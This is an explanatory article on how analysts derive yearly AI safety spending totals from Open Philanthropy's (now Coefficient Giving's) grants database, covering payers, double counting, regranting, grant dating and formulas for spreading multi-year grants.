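# Open Philanthropy's grants database as the main source for AI safety spending totals

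## What the grants database is and what it records

Open Philanthropy's grants database is a public list of grants from a funder that works on causes including malaria, factory farming and artificial intelligence (AI). Most published estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety start from this list. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, and that month it replaced the single database with a separate list for each of its funds.

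### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities backed by strong evidence for donors with little time to do the research. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, the partnership started in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and became an independent operation in 2017. GiveWell (2017) dates the separation to June of that year. The staff still mostly served one client, and Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes them as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of the organisation's history.

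In March 2015 the organisation made risks from AI a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks, and by August it had made an AI grant. Its earliest AI grants therefore predate the independent organisation. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a detailed estimate last updated in January 2025, gives 2017 as the founding year and presents its total of about $336 million for AI safety as money given since then. It is unclear from that wording whether the total includes the grants from 2015 and 2016.

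When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can pay into, alongside Good Ventures (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, the most in its history and over 50 per cent more than the year before. That total covers every cause, and Coefficient Giving now lists 14 funds, so a figure for AI alone has to come from a more detailed source than the annual letter.

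### What counts as AI safety spending, and why people add it up

In these estimates, AI safety spending means philanthropic money intended to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's page for its AI programme, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists misuse, accidents and harmful effects on society that could grow into global catastrophes. The programme funds technical research on accidents as well as work on strategy and policy. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses a similar definition, which excludes near-term concerns such as effects on the labour market, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

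The philanthropic total excludes company spending, although some of that money pays for the same kind of research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture cost about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate is based on guessed team sizes multiplied by typical salaries, then doubled to cover other costs. It also assumes that Anthropic has 164 employees, so it is no guide to what the companies spend now.

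People add up the philanthropic money partly because some donors treat a small total as a reason to give. Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, their tractability (how much progress more funding can buy) and their neglectedness, which it defines as the amount of philanthropic money a cause already attracts. Other things being equal, the less money a cause has, the more the next dollar should achieve. For example, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on lead poisoning, then brought together twelve partners who committed over $125 million. If a donor reasons this way about AI safety, an error in the yearly total directly affects the decision.

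*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compiles the numbers for people who are seeking grants, choosing where to donate or looking for work as grantmakers. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* used the database to criticise Open Philanthropy's priorities. It found that 68 per cent of the funder's money for technical safety in 2024 had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, and argued that very little was going directly to making systems safe. That argument depends on a list of individual grants, not just an annual total.

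### The five columns

Open Philanthropy let visitors download the whole database as a plain spreadsheet file. *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy on the open-data site DataHub, preserves the format in a 338-kilobyte file with five columns. The right-hand column of the table below shows what each of the five contains for an early AI grant to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

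| Column in the file | Kind of value | The FLI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | text | Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction |
| Organization Name | text | Future of Life Institute |
| Focus Area | text | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| Amount | number | $1,186,000 |
| Date | date | August 2015 |

The grant title usually gives the recipient's name and a few words about the grant's purpose, which are sometimes only "General Support" and a year. Nothing else in the file describes the work, so an analyst sorting grants by subject has to guess from the title or look up each grant elsewhere. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted grants mostly by title alone and warned that the sorting contained errors.

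The second column lists the organisation that receives the money. This is not always the organisation that does the research, and the FLI grant, discussed below, is an example.

The focus area is the category label that Open Philanthropy attached to each grant until funds replaced it. The AI focus area was "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the database shortened as in the table and which Open Philanthropy renamed "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025. Most totals begin with a filter on this column, so the choice of label can greatly affect the result. For example, Open Philanthropy lists six grants to FLI, but only the one in the table has the AI label. The other five, all for general support, total $726,000 and are labelled "Global Catastrophic Risks". A filter for the AI label captures 62 per cent of the money that FLI received from Open Philanthropy.

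The database records each grant's amount as a single figure, and these amounts vary widely. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* calculates a median of about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and a mean of $1.67 million. Because the mean is more than six times the median, a few large grants can determine whether a year's spending looks high or low. Missing a single large grant may distort the total more than misclassifying fifty small ones.

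Each entry has one date, which analysts use to assign the grant to a year. The file has no column for the body that paid, the years the money is meant to cover, or a second label for grants that serve two causes. Not every entry is a gift. The database's introduction, which DataHub reproduces, describes the entries as "grants, contracts, and investments we have recommended".

### What lies behind one entry

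From 2012 until mid-2025 the organisation also wrote a page about most of its grants, and the page for the FLI grant is unusually detailed. In January 2015 FLI held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk announced a donation of $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, read the first applications with Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser and now the head of Anthropic. They concluded that FLI would have to turn down good projects. Around May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy's representatives sat in on the review panel in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

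FLI funded 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. The projects included work on systems that learn human preferences from behaviour, but also a study of how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial and a project on autonomous weapons. A strict reading of the definitions above might exclude the economic study, but the database can't exclude it separately because the label applies to the whole grant.

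Open Philanthropy wrote that it "recommended" this money. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, an entry in the foundation's own list, gives the same sum but uses the word "awarded". The date in the table comes from that entry. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and approve a recommended grant, but another body, usually Good Ventures, pays for it. The payer can in principle refuse, but according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5 per cent of the grants that its leadership conditionally approves are funded, so a sum of recommendations is very close to a sum of grants made. Adding Open Philanthropy's list to Good Ventures' would double-count any grant that appears in both, as the FLI grant does.

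The $1,186,000 is a commitment, meaning the full value of the grant when it was approved, regardless of when the recipient receives or spends it. FLI's researchers had asked for one, two or three years of support, but the database records the whole sum under August 2015. Larger grants skew yearly totals more. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an $11 million grant in 2021 to CHAI, an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to last five years. Spread evenly, that would be $2.2 million a year, but the database counts all of it in 2021 and none in the following four years.

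Recent grants are larger still. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from 2026, reports $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. It also reports $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend. The Resolution grant alone nearly equals the $168 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed to its technical AI safety, security and field-building work in all of 2024.

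The FLI entry also illustrates regranting, which means passing grant money on to further recipients. FLI gave money from Musk and Open Philanthropy to researchers at universities and institutes, who carried out the 37 projects. Adding Musk's $10 million from the news, Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million from the database and roughly $7 million in awards from FLI's announcement would give a 2015 total of about $18 million, but donors had put in only about $11 million.

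AI safety funders routinely regrant each other's money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and gave out $6.67 million that year across all its causes. To avoid double counting, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to that fund from Open Philanthropy's total. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* leaves such overlaps in and says they should not change the overall picture. That is reasonable for 2025, since the bulletin lists about $3 million in giving by the Long-Term Future Fund, while Coefficient Giving gave hundreds of millions. The overlap would have mattered more in 2023, when Open Philanthropy's own AI safety spending was about $46 million and the transfer could have inflated that figure by almost 7 per cent.

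### Two kinds of total

A database total is a sum that an outside analyst computes from published entries. It depends on the filter, the download date and how the analyst treats regranting, and others can check it row by row. The organisation also reports its own total for AI giving, called here a stated total. Its staff can see every grant, including any that never reached the public list, but outsiders have to accept the organisation's definition of AI giving. For 2024, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million in technical safety grants before the year was over, while Coefficient Giving later stated $168 million for the full year and a broader range of work. For 2025, the database total is higher than the stated one. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about $400 million in 226 public grants, compared with a stated $351 million.

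## Who pays for the grants: Good Ventures and other donors

Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grants in the database, but most of the money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and several legal entities could pay it out. The entries don't name the payer, so they don't show whose money funded, for example, the $2,537,600 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

### From recommendation to payment

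In July 2019 Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, received $100,000 for a tournament on AI. Grants like this normally began with the staff of Open Philanthropy LLC. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, which describes the structure shortly before the organization changed its name, they investigated grants, recommended them and distributed the money. A separate research non-profit employed most of the people who studied causes and evaluated results. Good Ventures had no employees who could repeat the investigation, so it relied on the recommendation.

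Tuna and Moskovitz intended this division. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre at Stanford University that studies philanthropy, that instead of hiring staff for their foundation, they had wanted a separate project whose research and recommendations other donors could use too. The separation is mainly legal, though, because the two main donors also help to govern the organisation that advises them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of both the LLC's board and the research non-profit's, and Moskovitz as a member of both, which gives them two of the four seats on each.

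After the investigation, Open Philanthropy sent its recommendation to a payer. For some years after 2017, this was typically the Open Philanthropy Project fund, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Donors to such a fund give money to a public charity, which then owns it, and advise the charity on where to send it. The claim that most recommendations went there comes from an older Open Philanthropy description reproduced on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people and organisations. According to that description, most of the fund's money came from Tuna and Moskovitz, but other donors had also contributed in the past.

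The Metaculus grant nevertheless appears in Good Ventures' own list. Good Ventures described its website as a joint presentation of the foundation, an investment company and the Open Philanthropy Project fund. An entry on the site therefore doesn't prove that the foundation itself paid. The Metaculus money may well have come from the community foundation, possibly including a little from another donor.

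### The bodies that can pay

Between them, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures named five bodies that could pay for a grant or an investment.

| Body | Legal form | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | Private foundation, created in 2012 | Grants |
| Open Philanthropy Project fund | Donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Grants |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund, now Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code | Grants |
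| Open Philanthropy Advisors, now Coefficient Giving Advisors | Public charity under section 501(c)(3) | Grants, including those from funds with several donors |
| Good Ventures LLC | For-profit investment firm, created in 2012 | Investments |

The table omits the LLC and the research non-profit that employ most of the staff because, according to Coefficient Giving, they don't make grants. But the older description in LittleSis mentions some grants directly from the non-profit, so a few early entries may have had a sixth payer.

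US tax law heavily restricts lobbying by private foundations but gives social welfare organisations, such as the Action Fund, much more freedom. A funder with both can therefore fund AI policy work through the social welfare organisation. An analyst relying on the foundation's tax returns would miss any AI grants the Action Fund made.

### Counting one funder twice

Before Good Ventures rebuilt its website in November 2025, it offered a downloadable grants database there, with a warning that grants recommended by Open Philanthropy also appeared in Open Philanthropy's database. People who find the data elsewhere may not see that warning. DataHub's copy, *Good Ventures Grants*, has six columns, none of which identifies who recommended a grant. The file is 334 kilobytes, almost the same size as DataHub's copy of Open Philanthropy's list, and someone collecting data on AI funders could easily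 mistake the two files for the grants of two different funders.

Suppose there are three AI grants in a year. Open Philanthropy recommends the first two. Good Ventures pays for the first, and another donor pays for the second. Good Ventures chooses the third by itself.

| Grant | Money paid | In Open Philanthropy's list | In Good Ventures' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, Good Ventures pays | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |
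| Recommended, another donor pays | $2 million | $2 million | none |
| Good Ventures' own choice | $1 million | none | $1 million |
| Total | $9 million | $8 million | $7 million |

Adding the lists gives $15 million, although the recipients got only $9 million. An analyst can avoid this double counting by starting with Open Philanthropy's $8 million and adding only the $1 million that has no match there. The example also shows that a database total can be close to Good Ventures' giving while covering a different set of grants.

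Good Ventures funded $164 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2018 and about $19 million in other areas, or $183 million altogether, according to its own account, quoted in *Why isn't GV psychedelics grantmaking housed under Open Phil?* (Milan_Griffes, 2019). An analyst who treated the two organisations as separate funders would count the $164 million twice and get a total of $347 million, about 90 per cent too high.

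These figures cover every cause and include $74 million for GiveWell's top charities and other grants connected with GiveWell. GiveWell has its own list of grants, some of which were Good Ventures' awards (GiveWell, 2021), so adding up all three lists could count some health grants three times. This third count doesn't affect an AI total because GiveWell's recommendations are for global health and development.

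### Money from other donors

Open Philanthropy also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving said that treating the two organisations as the same was a fair assumption given its origins, but no longer quite true. Berger reported that these other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion directed in 2025, or about a fifth. Their contribution had more than doubled in a year while the total had grown by over half, so their share in 2024 was probably nearer 15 per cent.

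Berger doesn't say how much of the $200 million went to AI. If other donors paid for a fifth of AI grants, as they did on average, they would have covered about $80 million of the roughly $400 million that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted for 2025. But Coefficient Giving's two examples of multi-donor funds are for lead poisoning and economic growth, and each raised more than $120 million. Other donors' share of AI grants could be much smaller than a fifth, so deducting a fifth from a database total would be a guess.

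Since November 2025, each fund's page has listed the contributing donors who agree to be named. The names apply to the fund as a whole, so they don't show who paid for a particular grant. They also make another kind of double counting possible. If a donor's own published list includes a $10 million contribution to the AI fund, and an analyst adds it to the fund's grants, the analyst counts that money twice.

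Some of the money that other donors give on the staff's advice may never enter the database. Open Philanthropy once estimated that the staff member responsible for criminal justice reform had influenced gifts from other donors worth more than a quarter of the giving she managed for the organisation. It reported those gifts separately from its own giving, and supported a separate fund to make it easier for other donors to follow her recommendations. Similar advice about AI safety would raise total spending on AI safety without necessarily raising the database total.

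### Good Ventures' own grants and investments

The $19 million that Good Ventures gave in other areas in 2018 included grants to causes that Open Philanthropy had not chosen. When Milan_Griffes asked about grants for psychedelics research, Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that they were intentionally kept separate because they, like grants for Alzheimer's research, had not gone through Open Philanthropy's process for selecting causes. Leaving such grants out of the database probably has little effect on AI totals, because they were outside Open Philanthropy's focus areas, which included AI.

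Good Ventures LLC also invests in companies, sometimes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. For example, Good Ventures records a September 2021 investment in Kainomyx, which develops drugs for malaria and other parasitic diseases. Unlike a grant, an investment can return money. The LLC donates its net earnings to the foundation, which can then give them away. An analyst who counts both the investment and the later grants may count some of the same money twice.

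Investments can also be harder to value from public records. Open Philanthropy's *Impossible Foods* (2017) describes a research investment in a maker of plant-based meat, but the company asked Open Philanthropy to withhold several important details. None of these examples concerns AI, but they matter to an AI total mainly because they show why it helps to check whether an entry is a grant or an investment before including it.

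Public figures for the foundation don't solve the problem either. Grantable, a grant-search site that uses US tax returns, counts 493 grants worth $357.5 million from Good Ventures Foundation in 2024, though that figure needs checking against the return itself. Berger's growth rates imply that Open Philanthropy directed around $670 million that year, perhaps $570 million of it from Good Ventures. Payments through other bodies could explain part of the gap, and so could timing, because a tax return and a list of commitments can record the same grant in different years.

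Official statistics also credit funding to the payer. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* attribute $203.4 million of development finance in 2024 to Good Ventures Foundation and describe Coefficient Giving as its partner. In *Our Story*, on the rebuilt Good Ventures website, Moskovitz and Tuna write that Good Ventures has distributed more than $5 billion with support from Coefficient Giving's team. They mention AI among the causes but give no amount for it.

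### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes", particular lines of work within its wider focus areas, and by default would not expand into new causes. It estimated that these sub-causes made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. According to the announcement, Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and the reason was limited time and energy. Neither organisation published a list of the affected sub-causes, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*.

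The best evidence on AI comes from the effective altruism movement's online forum, where Open Philanthropy's chief executive shared the announcement. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) invited other donors to get in touch if they wanted to fund research on digital minds, that is, on whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. Good Ventures was not willing to fund that research at the time. In the discussion, Moskovitz said he worried that people might conclude that concerns about AI safety depend on machines becoming conscious. He objected to readers who reduced his reasons to public relations, and also mentioned "energy, attention, stress, political influence".

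The withdrawal also affected some organisations that worked on AI safety. Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong. Its head, Oliver Habryka, complained that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone despite its work on AI. He described the policy as a blacklist of people and methods connected with the rationality community, which is centred on LessWrong. Moskovitz disputed much of Habryka's argument but confirmed that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if supporting it seemed beneficial on balance. He also acknowledged that the policy used "broad strokes" because he couldn't know every grantee.

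Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work outside AI that he lacked conviction about. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Rethink Priorities reported losing support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It also attributed a loss of funding for digital sentience research to the shift, but called that part of its estimate speculative.

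Good Ventures later relaxed some of these limits. According to an October 2025 update in the forum discussion, it would again consider funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on long-run strategy, case by case. The update suggests that Good Ventures had been reluctant to fund some of this work too, but doesn't establish that all of it was part of the 2024 withdrawal.

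The effect on a yearly AI total was probably small. Ten per cent of the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023 is less than $5 million, and a single large grant can change the total by more than that. But without Good Ventures, a small field such as digital minds could lose its main source of money.

The database can't directly show how a funder's preferences affect which grants staff pursue, because it has no entries for grants they decide not to pursue. The 99.5 per cent funding rate for conditionally approved grants doesn't measure this effect either, since staff have little reason to propose a grant they know the funder will refuse. Habryka argued that staff could no longer make many of the grants they considered most valuable. Berger agreed that the effect was "non-trivial" but thought that whether it was huge was a matter of judgement.

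A fall in grants for some kind of AI work after June 2024 could therefore mean that Open Philanthropy's staff thought less of it, or only that Good Ventures would not fund it. Another donor might have funded the same work on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and the database entry would then look the same as before. If grants for digital minds become more common after October 2025, part of the increase may come from Good Ventures relaxing its limits rather than from a change in the staff's opinion of the research.

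## From grant entries to a yearly total

To get a yearly total from the grants database, an analyst obtains the entries, selects the ones about AI safety, assigns each to a year, corrects the amounts, removes regranted money and adds up what is left. Most of these steps involve a choice, so two careful people can get very different totals from the same entries.

### Obtaining, selecting and dating the entries

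Open Philanthropy's website appears to have generated the spreadsheet each time a visitor requested it, so a download showed that day's list. Copies elsewhere can be older. DataHub's page for its copy still has automatic quarterly downloads on a to-do list. Some entries in Good Ventures' download had two topics in one cell, such as "Scientific Research; Transformative Basic Science", so a filter for an exact match on either topic would miss them.

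Since November 2025, analysts have had to work from the funds' separate lists. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each list covers the fund's whole history, so the AI fund's list should include grants that Open Philanthropy made years before the fund existed. Analysts can also use other people's copies, though these can differ from the original in small ways. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* is one of 2,625 copied entries. It lists the recipient of two general-support grants to Lightcone Infrastructure as Lighthaven, an event venue, so a search by recipient could miss them.

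Analysts usually start with grants in the AI focus area, and some add capacity building grants or search grant titles for other work on AI. They then assign each grant to a year by its award date, but the funder and the recipient may give different dates. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates a grant of $4,132,488 to February 2025, while Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the same amount under April 2024. On Open Philanthropy's website, the grant was listed directly after one with "February 2025" in its title, so the funder's records seem consistent with each other.

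The disagreement moves $4.1 million between years, which is 9 per cent of the 2023 total in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. It also makes mixing sources risky, because someone who used Epoch's page for 2024 and the funder's list for 2025 would count the grant twice.

### Two formulas for a yearly total

Let *a* be a grant's commitment, and let *r* be the part of it that the recipient passes on to others and that the analyst already counts in the recipient's own list. For most grants *r* is zero. The usual database total books each grant in the year of its approval:

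T(y) = Σ (a − r), summed over the selected grants approved in year y

The alternative spreads each grant evenly over its term. If the term lasts M months, and m(y) of those months fall in year y, then:

S(y) = Σ (a − r) × m(y) / M, summed over all the selected grants

A five-year grant that starts in January contributes 12/60, or a fifth, of its value to each of five years. Over a long enough period both formulas give the same sum but divide it differently between years. T(y) measures how much the funder decided to give in a year. S(y) is a rough estimate of how much the recipients had available to spend, which is closer to what a donor needs to judge how neglected a field is.

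The second formula requires the duration of every grant, but Open Philanthropy's file has no column for it. Other funders publish it in a separate field. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's entry *Georgetown University* lists 24 months for a $2 million grant in 2019. For Open Philanthropy's grants, an analyst has to look for the duration in the written summaries, which the organisation stopped producing for most grants in mid-2025.

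Software may miss a grant's term even when the entry states it. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) reproduces a September 2025 entry for a $28,675,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research organisation. The period field is empty, but the entry's text gives a term of three years. A program that reads only the fields and assumes one year when the period is blank would triple the grant's yearly value.

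### Three large grants, counted both ways

Grants to three organisations show how much the choice of formula matters. In January 2019, Georgetown University received $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises policymakers on AI and other technologies. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* attributes the grant's unusual size partly to the long commitment a new centre needs.

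CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, received its own five-year grant in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the grant at $11 million, but the entry now lists $11,955,246, which the table below uses.

The third is the three-year, $68 million commitment to Epoch AI in 2026. Epoch AI lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the commitment, so it probably records each year's instalment separately. Adding up recipients' own lists would therefore give a much lower total for 2026 than using the funder's list.

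The table assumes that the CHAI and CSET terms began in the month of the award and that Epoch's began in October 2026. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Year | All three, booked at approval | CSET, spread | CHAI, spread | Epoch AI, spread | All three, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55.0 | 11.0 | – | – | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 11.0 | – | – | 11.0 |
| 2021 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 2.4 | – | 13.4 |
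| 2022 | 0 | 11.0 | 2.4 | – | 13.4 |
| 2023 | 0 | 11.0 | 2.4 | – | 13.4 |
| 2024 | 0 | – | 2.4 | – | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 0 | – | 2.4 | – | 2.4 |
| 2026 | 68.0 | – | – | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2027 | 0 | – | – | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 2028 | 0 | – | – | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 2029 | 0 | – | – | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Counting these grants in the year they were approved makes the 2019 figure five times as large as spreading them across years does. It also adds nothing to 2022 or 2023, when the two centres had about $13 million a year to spend from these grants. For 2026, the two methods differ by a factor of twelve.

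One early estimate seems not to have counted every grant in full in the year it was approved. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reports that 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, used the grants database to estimate that the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The CSET grant alone was $55 million, so 80,000 Hours must have either spread it across years or left it out.

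Spreading a grant evenly is only an approximation, though. A new centre takes time to hire staff, so CSET probably spent less than $11 million in its first year. The stated term can also differ from the period in which the money is spent. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38,920,000 over three years, which would end in mid-2024. But according to an article on CSET's website, the new money would sustain the centre through 2025. The article also put the grant at $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's entry.

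Renewals cause a smaller problem. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from August 2016, so CHAI's first grant still had seven months to run when the second arrived. The formula's estimate of CHAI's monthly funding more than triples for those months, then falls by about a third when the first grant ends. CHAI's actual spending probably did not follow that pattern.

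### A trend line from seven yearly totals

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis done as part of a paid work trial at Epoch, counted grants as of their approval dates and looked for a trend. The downloadable file had only three grants with the AI label, while the website showed 107. The analysis treated the website's labels as correct and used them. Filtering the file alone would have silently dropped about 97 per cent of the grants.

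The analysis then converted the amounts to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. Giving rose by about $9.3 million a year on average, and the line accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation between years. Extending the line and allowing for inflation of 1.75 per cent a year gave $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. Metaculus forecasters at the time expected $70.4 million for 2025 and $125 million for 2030. Coefficient Giving later stated $351 million for 2025, far more than either forecast.

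The evidence for the trend was weaker than the analysis suggests. It claims 90 per cent confidence that giving had grown, calculated by subtracting the p-value of 0.114 from one. But a p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no trend, so subtracting it from one doesn't give the probability that the trend is real. With only seven data points, the published standard error of $4.88 million gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

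Much of the slope also comes from CSET. For the years 2015 to 2021, with 2018 in the middle, the slope of the fitted line is:

slope = Σ (y − 2018) × T(y) / 28

The divisor, 28, is the sum of the years' squared distances from 2018. The 2021 total has three times the weight of the 2019 total, and the 2018 total has none. CSET received $55 million in 2019. In 2021 it received the $38.9 million grant and another of $8 million, which Open Philanthropy dates to January. In 2020 dollars, these yearly totals are roughly $56 million and $45 million, so CSET contributes (1 × 56 + 3 × 45) / 28, or about $6.8 million a year.

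Assuming the analysis included all three grants, the upward trend for all other recipients combined was only about $2.5 million a year. The published slope and forecast imply that the seven yearly totals sum to about $216 million, so CSET accounted for nearly half of that. Without CSET, the same method would have predicted a little under $40 million for 2025.

Spreading the two CSET grants with known terms over those terms, while counting every other grant in the year it was approved, would reduce the slope from $9.3 million to about $6 million a year. The slope would be lower because part of the 2021 grant would fall in years after the line ends. The analysis also tested whether individual grants were getting larger or smaller. The fitted line for grant size fell by about $0.3 million a year but explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation, so it provides almost no evidence of a trend.

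### Removing money that another fund passes on

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* covers more years and several funders. It counts about $336 million, or 12 per cent, of Open Philanthropy's $2.8 billion in giving as AI safety spending. With a mean grant of $1.67 million, that total implies about 200 grants. Its chart shows an average increase of about $13 million a year, but that includes money from other funders, so it can't be compared directly with the $9.3 million above.

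The chart combines several funders, so it leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made up about half of LTFF's money. The analysis estimates that about two-thirds of LTFF's grants concern AI, or $4.3 million in 2023. If Open Philanthropy's $46 million for that year already excludes its grants to LTFF, the two funders together gave about $50 million.

Leaving out the transfer is right for a total across funders, but it understates Open Philanthropy's own contribution to AI safety, because the $3.1 million it gave LTFF in 2023 helped pay for AI grants. If LTFF spent that money like the rest of its budget, about $2.1 million of it went to AI safety. A total for Open Philanthropy alone should include that amount.

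It can also be hard to know how much to subtract. Open Philanthropy recommended $7,783,000 over two years to Effective Altruism Funds, which runs LTFF, for regranting through LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy later recommended another $3,150,000 and then $5,026,513, both of which also covered operating expenses. None of the three grant descriptions lists each fund's share, so an analyst has to find LTFF's share in LTFF's own records.

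These grants weren't in the AI focus area either, because Open Philanthropy filed them under its work on growing the community of people concerned with catastrophic risks. An analyst who selects only the AI label has already excluded them, so subtracting them would make the total about $16 million too low across the years concerned. The subtraction makes sense only for a broader selection that included them.

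As with LTFF, money from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, can be counted twice. The agency planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over two years, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $10 million of that for 2023. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, so adding the agency's full amount to Open Philanthropy's grants could count about $2.5 million a year twice.

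Mistakes in the last step, adding up the figures, are easier to find. In the discussion of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a reader noticed that the total in a table of funders should have been $189 million, not $169 million, and the table's maker corrected it. Anyone can check a sum from the table, but finding a double-counted transfer requires knowing where each funder's money came from.

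### Amounts that change after publication

Two people who follow the same steps can get different totals if they download the entries at different times, because staff sometimes revise the amount of an existing grant but keep its original award date. Open Philanthropy updated CHAI's 2021 grant in April 2024, so a database total for 2021 could change more than three years after the award. The entry gives the month of the update but not the earlier amount. A sum of $11,955,246 would normally round to $12 million, so the $11 million in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* may come from a copy that predates the update.

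A grant for internships at CHAI changed more in proportion to its size. Open Philanthropy once listed it as $500,000 over two years. A later copy in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* has $1,050,000 for the same two-year term, with a note that the amount changed in May 2025. The extra $550,000 was presumably a new decision, but anyone who downloads the list now will count it in the year of the original grant. Open Philanthropy also revised a total of $113,372 for individuals in March 2023, without explaining why.

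A refund can also change the original grant entry. Open Philanthropy published an entry for AI policy scholarships before it knew which applicants would accept, and planned to add the full amount later. According to Longterm Wiki's copy, it then changed the amount to reflect $700 returned in September 2020. A $700 correction makes no practical difference to a yearly total. But if Open Philanthropy treated a refund of several million dollars the same way, the total for the original year would fall, and no negative entry would appear in the year the money came back.

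Grants in foreign currencies raise a related question. The database records them in dollars, at the exchange rate when the conversion took place, and that rate varies from grant to grant:

| Grant | Amount in pounds | Amount in dollars | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford, technical AI governance | £4,251,555 | $5,423,018 | 1.28 |
| Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) | £845,790 | $1,037,061 | 1.23 |
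| London Initiative for Safe AI | £1,268,000 | $1,647,005 | 1.30 |

The Open Philanthropy grant to Oxford would be worth $5.21 million at the exchange rate used for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, and $5.52 million at the rate in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. The gap of about $309,000 is larger than the median AI safety grant. An analyst who converts every pound amount at one annual rate will therefore get a slightly different total from one who uses the dollar amounts in the database.

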